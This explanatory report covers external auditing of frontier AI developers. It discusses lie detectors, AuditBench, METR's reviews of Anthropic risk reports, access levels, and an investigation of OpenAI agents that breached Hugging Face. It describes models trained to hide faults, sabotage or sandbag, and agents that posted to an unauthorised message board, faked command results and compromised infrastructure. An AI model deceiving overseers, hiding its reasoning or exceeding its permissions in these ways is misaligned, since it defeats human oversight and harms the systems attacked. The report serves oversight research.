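Access to a single inner layer improved lie detection more than thousands of extra transcripts did, but the best detectors had both. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score of a detector with access to one layer from 0.92 to 0.98. The need for access also varied between models. A detector that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. A rule based on one model could require too much or too little access for another.

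These good scores come from tests where models were instructed to lie, as in the detectors' training data. On new kinds of lie, the average score for detectors with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model changed its usual answer because the user had stated a harmful intent. On these lies, detectors for two of the models did no better than chance, and access to inner layers gave slightly worse results than using probabilities alone. The detectors may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lie.

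An auditor looking for a hidden objective would not usually have labelled examples of the chatbot lying about it, so the score of 0.67 is a better guide to that audit than 0.99. A score of 0.67 means that a lie ranks above an honest reply only about two times in three.

The study has other limits. Its classifiers are tiny, and its largest language model is an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. The simulated auditor never used gradients or fine-tuning. A human auditor or a better detector might do more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what each bundle of resources makes possible.

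### When black-box tools did better

*AuditBench* tested a wider range of tools on models with hidden faults. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to disclose the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model with one additional tool at a time and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

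With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. Its best tool, which needed no access to internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second AI model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. The white-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

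One white-box tool, which steered the models towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which misled the agent.

The best tools were black-box, meaning they did not expose the target's weights or activations. They made the target continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or start its reply with words the agent had chosen. A public chat window usually does not allow this, so an outside auditor may still need the developer's help. The ranking of the tools may also change as agents improve, since the agent never used the basic tool for continuing text in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

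Black-box testing can also succeed when a model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human auditor with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly. The automated summaries alone exposed only one saboteur, because the few incriminating conversations were lost among thousands of mildly strange ones. In this case, a human reader probably added more than access to the models' internals would have.

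Outputs were less reliable in the sandbagging contest, because the red team had trained the models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Outputs seem to be enough when a fault shows in behaviour and the auditor knows where to look, but much less reliable when training has made a faulty model look normal.

### What to ask for

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to see a model's raw chain of thought and activations, to be able to fine-tune it, and to have versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer steers its models to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Apollo would use this access itself, since it tests models for deception, but the o3 experiment supports its case for audits that make claims about deception. The results don't support the same list for every audit, and the lender's auditor would gain more from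 permission to send thousands of extra applications.

If most of the benefit comes from one inner layer near the output, an auditor looking for lies could start by requesting only that layer's activations, and the developer could keep the rest of the model private. But the same finding would not justify a developer's refusal to allow fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which was the only method that reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance.

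More access also takes more work to use. The researchers needed two more copies of the model and considerable computing power to train the text-description tool, which generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that outside evaluators, including Apollo and METR, lack time as well as model access. An auditor who gets the activations but has only a few days and no suitable tools might learn more from better-designed conversations with the model.

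## What training data, records and staff can show

A model's weights contain no readable record of how it was trained. Two developers could produce chatbots with equally reassuring chains of thought, one by leaving the chain of thought alone during training and the other by penalising the model whenever it wrote something suspicious there. To find out which method a developer used, an auditor has to read the training code or question the people who ran it.

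Other claims concern the developer more than the model, and checking them calls for outside-the-box information. The same weights can run behind a safety filter for customers and without one for the developer's own contractors. An auditor also can't learn from the weights which tests the developer ran but didn't publish, or how much work its engineers now give the model. In early 2026, METR assessed AI agents that worked inside four developers, where an outsider with an account on the public product could not have observed them.

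### A health score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that scored patients on how likely they were to need complex care, so that those with high scores could get extra support. The program guided the care of more than 70 million people in the United States, according to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*. The researchers had the scores and health records of patients at one academic medical centre, so they could compare each patient's score with how ill the patient was. Black patients got lower scores than white patients who were equally ill, so they were less likely to get the extra support.

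The fault lay in the target, the quantity that the developers had trained the program to predict. They had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. Sicker patients do generally cost more, but *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that spending also depends on access to care, which Black patients had less of. In simplified form:

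expected cost = cost of the care a patient needs × share of that care the patient gets

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care in a year. One gets all of it, while the other lives far from a clinic and gets $7,000 worth. If a program predicts their costs perfectly and sets the cut-off for extra support at $8,000, only the first will qualify.

An auditor who compared the program's predictions with the patients' bills might have found nothing wrong. The weights could have shown which facts about a patient raised the predicted cost, but not that cost was a poor measure of need. The auditor needed to know what the program was trained to predict and have a separate record of the patients' health to see that.

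Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, and that they warned results from one algorithm at one centre may not apply elsewhere.

A lender's auditor should also ask what the model was trained to predict. If it was trained to predict the profit on each loan, it could give higher scores to borrowers who pay a lot of late fees. The auditor could not tell from the scores alone that the lender was treating profitable borrowers as creditworthy.

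### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor might ask for more than training data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information into four kinds. The paper is about internal auditors, who report to the company's own board, but an external auditor can use the same division to notice what is missing from the material a developer offers.

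| Kind | Examples | What an audit loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, organisation charts | The auditor doesn't know what the developer has committed to, or who can stop a release |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, designs for safety controls | The auditor knows the policy but not how the developer means to carry it out |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, internal test results | The auditor can't tell whether staff follow the procedure or how often it fails |
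| Technical | Logs, monitoring systems, code, model evaluations | The auditor has to take the developer's word that a safeguard was running |

Structural and procedural documents are usually the easiest to hand over, but an audit that examines only these can pass a company whose safeguards don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident-handling policies, but investigators found that it had left known software weaknesses unpatched.

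Anthropic had a similar gap between design and practice. It uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block help with building biological weapons, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. But until April 2026 the classifiers did not cover conversations with its contractors, which numbered about 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. It had not noticed the problem earlier, according to a blog post on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

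An auditor who tested the public chatbot would presumably have found the filters working. The safety policy and the classifier's design would not have exposed the gap either. Nobody had noticed the failure, so incident records could not have listed it and staff could not have mentioned it in an interview. The auditor would have needed technical evidence, such as a list of every route to the model, checked against logs of the conversations the classifiers had screened.

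Technical evidence is also the most sensitive kind. Gomez and colleagues describe a compromise in which insiders keep the most sensitive material and outside specialists rely on checked answers to detailed questions. They give the example of a review that METR carried out for Anthropic in 2025.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. METR has reviewed several of them, usually with access to material that the public versions leave out. METR mostly assesses Anthropic's own argument and evidence.

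The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report, a draft critique by an internal team, and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. It also answered questions in writing and on calls.

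Many of the written answers responded to an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Another was that the model had no capabilities that depended on tools METR didn't have. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

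Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because a model under such pressure may learn to omit its bad intentions from its written reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss them. Anthropic's first answer may have been an honest mistake, which suggests that even a cooperative developer doesn't always know its own training history until someone asks about it.

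METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's answers, including its estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, although Anthropic shared some of its method. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

In March 2026 METR reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had given it five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and it worried that the model might have recognised the tests. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

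### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI could automate scientific research, including research on AI itself. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, because the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative.

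METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this survey inadequate. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent, so even sixteen identical answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

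Five of the 16 employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so the exercise was likely to shift the results toward lower risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

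Anthropic's public documents already mentioned the five employees, but METR learned more from the non-public material. The questionnaire opened with a statement that the survey was a main input on whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both might encourage reassuring answers. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, although Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

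METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people still chose the direction. METR added that Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be automated before, for example, dangerous work in biology. It suggested surveying more people, letting them answer with any percentage, and tracking other signs of progress, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power.

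METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's extra material, which included examples of the model's mistakes, pointed towards lower risk, but METR also needed evidence from outside the report. It relied on its own tests and on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. An auditor would not have that public record for a model used only inside the company. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed such a model, Model 2, in August 2026 and has no plans to release it.

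### Two versions of the August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic had said in the public version of its next risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR also had the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that that version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

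The public wording was true but much vaguer than the private estimate of 1.97. A speed-up of 1.2 would also be "not yet" a factor of two. A year's worth of research would take ten months at 1.2 and just over six at 1.97, a difference that matters to a reader trying to judge how soon the next model might arrive.

The private material also affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR, which had seen extensive other non-public data, thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

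The amount of material varied even between reviews of the same report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed the August report could easily assume that both reviews were equally deep.

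### What interviews add

Employees can contradict their employer or explain what a document leaves out, such as why a team abandoned a test or which safeguard people routinely bypass. In 2025 METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately.

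By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the company's answers, but a single interview is a weak test. Suppose one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer is wrong. If the auditor picks n of them at random and all of them speak frankly, then

chance of missing the problem = 0.9ⁿ

If one in ten employees knows about a problem, an auditor who interviews one employee at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. With ten interviews the chance falls to 35 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent takes 29. The real chance is probably higher, because volunteers are not a random sample and employees may not speak frankly about their employer.

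Even frank employees can be wrong about their own work. METR doubted the February survey partly because its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effects from people who use it. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR team behind it judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted from the assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

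Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. An engineer may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days, but still wait as long as before for the training run to finish. An auditor who asked staff only how much faster they worked would learn little about how fast the models were improving.

Interviews are more useful when the auditor can check the answers against other evidence. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR used an interview with one member of Anthropic's staff, a questionnaire, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and a few tests of its own. But most of this evidence came from Anthropic, so the interview and the scores were not independent of each other. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to that of staff, could more easily check an answer against the company's records.

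To reach employees it could not interview, METR also asked Anthropic to let staff read the company's answers to the 2025 checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. An auditor using both checks should do the interviews first, because employees who have read the official answers can no longer give an independent account.

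## Remote channels: interfaces, early versions and document reviews

Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public products and public information. Auditors can sometimes get more access without visiting the developer. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports through documents, written questions and calls, and a developer can give an auditor in another country access to an unreleased model by sending a login.

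| Channel | What the auditor sees | How long it lasts | Who decides | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Replies from the released product, with its filters on | As long as the developer offers that version | The developer, which sets terms for all customers | Filters hide what the model can do, and rate limits keep samples small |
| Research account with credits or higher limits | Usually the same replies, but more of them | Until the credits or the agreement run out | The developer, which picks the researchers | The filters may stay on, and the developer can end the arrangement |
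| Early version, or one with fewer safeguards | Replies from an unreleased model, sometimes with its chain of thought | Often a week or less | The developer | The auditor runs out of time, or the model changes before release |
| Government testing agreement | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Varies; up to 30 days before release under a voluntary US scheme | The developer and the government | The institute can't insist on access, and may not publish its results |
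| Methodology review | The design and results of the developer's own tests | Agreed case by case | The developer | The tests may not have followed the written method |
| Unredacted report | The developer's full argument and evidence | Agreed case by case, sometimes after release | The developer | The auditor can't check some of the evidence or see what the report omits |

### Public and research accounts

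Auditors usually query a public model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send questions and collect the replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that rate limits can keep the sample too small for a reliable result.

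Rate limits matter most for claims that something almost never happens. To show a failure rate below one in a million, an auditor needs three million tests without a failure. At 10,000 questions a day, that would take 300 days, and the developer might replace the model before the auditor finished. A research account with ten times the limit would cut this to 30 days. If each reply cost one cent, the auditor would also need $30,000, which free credits could cover.

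Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon are among the companies that have given METR access and an allowance of tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. But a larger allowance doesn't remove a model's safeguards. And an auditor who can test only the released product will find any dangerous ability after the public has access to it.

An auditor who gets a strange result in March may also be unable to repeat it in April because the developer has updated the model. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to keep access to the version they tested after a newer one replaces it, so that someone else can repeat the test.

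### Early versions and versions with fewer safeguards

Before release, a developer can let an auditor query the nearly finished model or checkpoints from earlier in training. It can also offer a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some developers let the auditor read the raw chain of thought or turn off the filters that run separately from the model. Charnock and colleagues still class all of this as black-box access, because the auditor sees only text.

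Comparing versions helps an auditor work out why a chatbot refused, which an ordinary black-box audit can't show. Suppose an auditor asks three versions the same 100 dangerous questions. The helpful-only version answers 60 correctly, the normal model without its filter answers 20, and the normal model with its filter answers 3. The model evidently knows enough to answer at least 60, and most of the protection comes from its training to refuse. A developer that planned to sell the model without the filter would know to expect 20 dangerous answers rather than 3.

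The main problem with this channel is lack of time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Auditors spend part of any access period preparing, so doubling its length can more than double the time left for testing. If an auditor needs three days to connect to the model and fix the testing software, and each full round of tests takes two days, then five days allow one round and 20 days allow eight. Averaging eight rounds cuts the random error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The auditor could also use some of the time to follow up odd results. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually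 can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

But a longer testing window before release has to start earlier, when the model is less finished. The developer may then change the model so much that the results no longer apply, as METR found with GPT-4. Unless the developer delays the release, the auditor has to choose between rushed tests of a nearly final version and careful tests of an earlier one.

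Some developers divide the work among specialists. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said that AISI had tested its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, along with an early version of the safeguards. METR measured general autonomy and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in a task to get a high score. Pattern Labs tested hacking skills, and Apollo tested for deception. The developer had paid some private consultants but said that payment did not depend on their findings. Specialists who arrive with their tests ready can learn more in a short testing period, though perhaps none of them will see how the separate risks combine.

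### Government institutes

The US government's testing body, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards.

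The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where government testers could compare a model's answers about weapons with secret information that a private auditor may not see.

Both institutes have received information about safeguards too. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of their filters, descriptions of how the safeguards fit together, lists of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assigned to messages. A tester who sees the scores can tell which of two attacks came closer to succeeding and improve it step by step, whereas an ordinary user learns only that a filter blocked a message.

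Since June 2026, a voluntary scheme has also let the US government ask developers for up to 30 days of early access to certain models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The 30-day maximum is about 21 business days, close to the European minimum. Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review in June, when the White House was still urging Meta to join.

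CAISSI is small for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said CAISSI officials had begun to answer informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

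Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. But as long as CAISSI doesn't publish its results, its tests can inform the government without giving anyone else a reason to trust a model.

The British institute has more money but can also lose its access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

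According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph, the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, but dropped the request in October. The developers can now give AISI early access without defying Washington, but they don't have to.

Some uncertainty remained after the reversal. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that in August the White House had finalised a framework for testing models but had not released it. In mid-October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it restricts sharing with foreign governments.

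### Reading the developer's own tests

In a methodology review, the auditor assesses whether the developer's tests could have found the problem they were designed to detect. The developer may offer only yes-or-no assurances. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A written description of the tests is more useful because it shows the auditor how many questions the developer asked and how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities.

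Full transcripts are better still. For example, a developer might report that its model completed 10 of 100 hacking tasks. If the transcripts show that a broken tool ruined 40 of the attempts, the model succeeded in 10 of the 60 fair attempts, or about 17 per cent. Transcripts can also show whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues warn that results from such tests can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around the safeguards.

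METR published a methodology review in October 2025 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. It also contributed to STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose to show that their tests for chemical and biological dangers were rigorous (METR, 2025). With a standard list, an auditor can notice missing information without knowing the company well.

An unredacted risk report also gives the auditor the developer's argument about what its tests mean. The auditor doesn't need a particular version of the model to stay online, so the review can take place after release. For instance, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 report in May.

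This channel's weakness is that the auditor starts from the developer's account. METR (2026) did not consider that account enough to accept the February report's conclusion.

Documents and model access can't fully replace each other. According to Charnock and colleagues, a backdoor would be very hard to find through questions alone, even for an auditor who had read all the training data and the model's specification. They add that extra documents are of little use in a short window, because the auditor won't have time to study them.

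### Three levels of access

The EU Code requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It recognises three standards (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes) but does not specify the access each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match them.

| | AL1: best practice | AL2: state of the art | AL3: more innovative |
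|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning and direct tests of the filters |
| Training data | Excluded sources, topics that could help with both good and harmful uses, and the subjects of safety training | Same as AL1 | Also a detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
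| Use of the model | System prompt, tools and permissions | Also non-public settings | Also the design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's tests | Assurances about results and methods | Also a detailed description of the methods | Also full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards, with the design and performance of the filters | Same as AL1 | Also the filters' thresholds, safety training data and rules on staff access |
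| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Even larger jumps, when the release decision depends on the audit |

Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, although it gives far more access than a public account. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluations fell short of AL1 on time alone.

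AL2 lets the auditor change the model through fine-tuning, which can run on the developer's servers without exposing the weights. It also provides output probabilities, which can partly make up for limited testing time. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of getting each of 200 multiple-choice questions right. An auditor who asks every question once will measure 70 per cent, give or take about 6 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 40 rounds of the same questions, but an auditor who can see the probabilities can read off the 70 per cent in one round. This works only if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it produces in that run.

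Developers have offered each of AL2's main kinds of model access, though not necessarily together, and Charnock and colleagues think all of AL2 is feasible now. AL3 is more experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the case for it rests on studies of open models.

The levels are a useful shared vocabulary, but they don't fit every claim. In the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues, most of the benefit came from a single inner layer. Charnock and colleagues count limited views of activations as grey-box access but leave them out of AL2, so an auditor looking for lies would need access between AL2 and AL3.

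Charnock and colleagues expect companies to mix levels in this way. They acknowledge that they relied on public accounts of current practice, so developers may privately give some evaluators more access than the levels suggest.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and argue that access should increase with the level. They grade confidence rather than depth of access because an auditor could inspect every weight in a model without learning that the developer uses a more dangerous one internally.

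At AAL-1, the auditor mainly assesses a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.

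At AAL-3 the auditor would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues don't think either level is feasible yet.

The access they have in mind includes model internals, training details, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Computing records could reveal, for example, a large training run that nobody had mentioned to the auditor. For material too sensitive to share, they suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise it. The material would stay inside the company, but the auditor would need a reason to trust the summary.

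A high level of assurance can also expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true, for instance because the developer has changed the model.

### What four companies shared with METR

METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, resembled AAL-2 in scope. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI, including models the public could not use, to find out whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

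METR assessed means through its own tests and the companies' accounts of how they worked with agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess motive, METR looked at incidents the companies had reported to it privately and at what their training methods rewarded. To assess opportunity, it examined how the companies monitored their agents.

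The most useful technical disclosure may have been about the models' architecture. It showed that none of the companies' most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought therefore has a chance of catching a complicated plan. METR also tested models with their reasoning turned off, but poor scores alone could not have ruled out a hidden ability to reason at length.

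A model's architecture can't show that its written reasoning is honest. To assess this, METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements don't rule out accidental training pressure, such as the pressure Anthropic discovered only after METR's questions in 2025, so the exercise still depended on how well the companies knew their own training.

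METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR says its broad access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier assessments needed.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could use in the joint public report. METR let companies leave silently before giving that approval, partly because, it said, it depends on good relationships with them. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may make the industry look safer than it is.

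One part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who had tested Anthropic's monitoring software from inside the company, with access to its internal systems, rather than through a remote channel.

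## Working inside the developer: on-site investigators and embedded evaluators

After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers work in its offices to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, joined them as a contractor. They published their findings and an unusually full account of their access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

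### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked to add the last question and set the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July.

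The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each set of records. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of another OpenAI model, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate, to analyse the records. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth over the whole investigation.

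The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The team asked for more and got about 200 others, along with a full copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and the copy arrived late on the last day. In their draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

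OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August. They learned that OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. To measure the gap, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search, then used a larger sample to estimate that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

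On 15 and 16 August the team worked with a much fuller set. OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them. They matched six more to an agent in the set. If agents outside the set had written 5 per cent of the messages, the chance of finding at most one stray among 100 would have been

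0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04

The set therefore probably included nearly all the agents that mattered, although many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

From the fuller records, the researchers also discovered that agents had faked command results, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of their transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which the researchers had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent. A report written after the July visit would have missed the faked results and repeated the mistake about PHASEONE.

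Once the researchers had better access, their main difficulty was reading the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 70 years to read them all. The researchers gave most of the work to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied.

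The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its repairs would work. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. Readers therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did during one week, but only OpenAI's word that it has dealt with the cause.

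### Testing before the final version

About 95 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who tested only models about to be released would never have seen that model.

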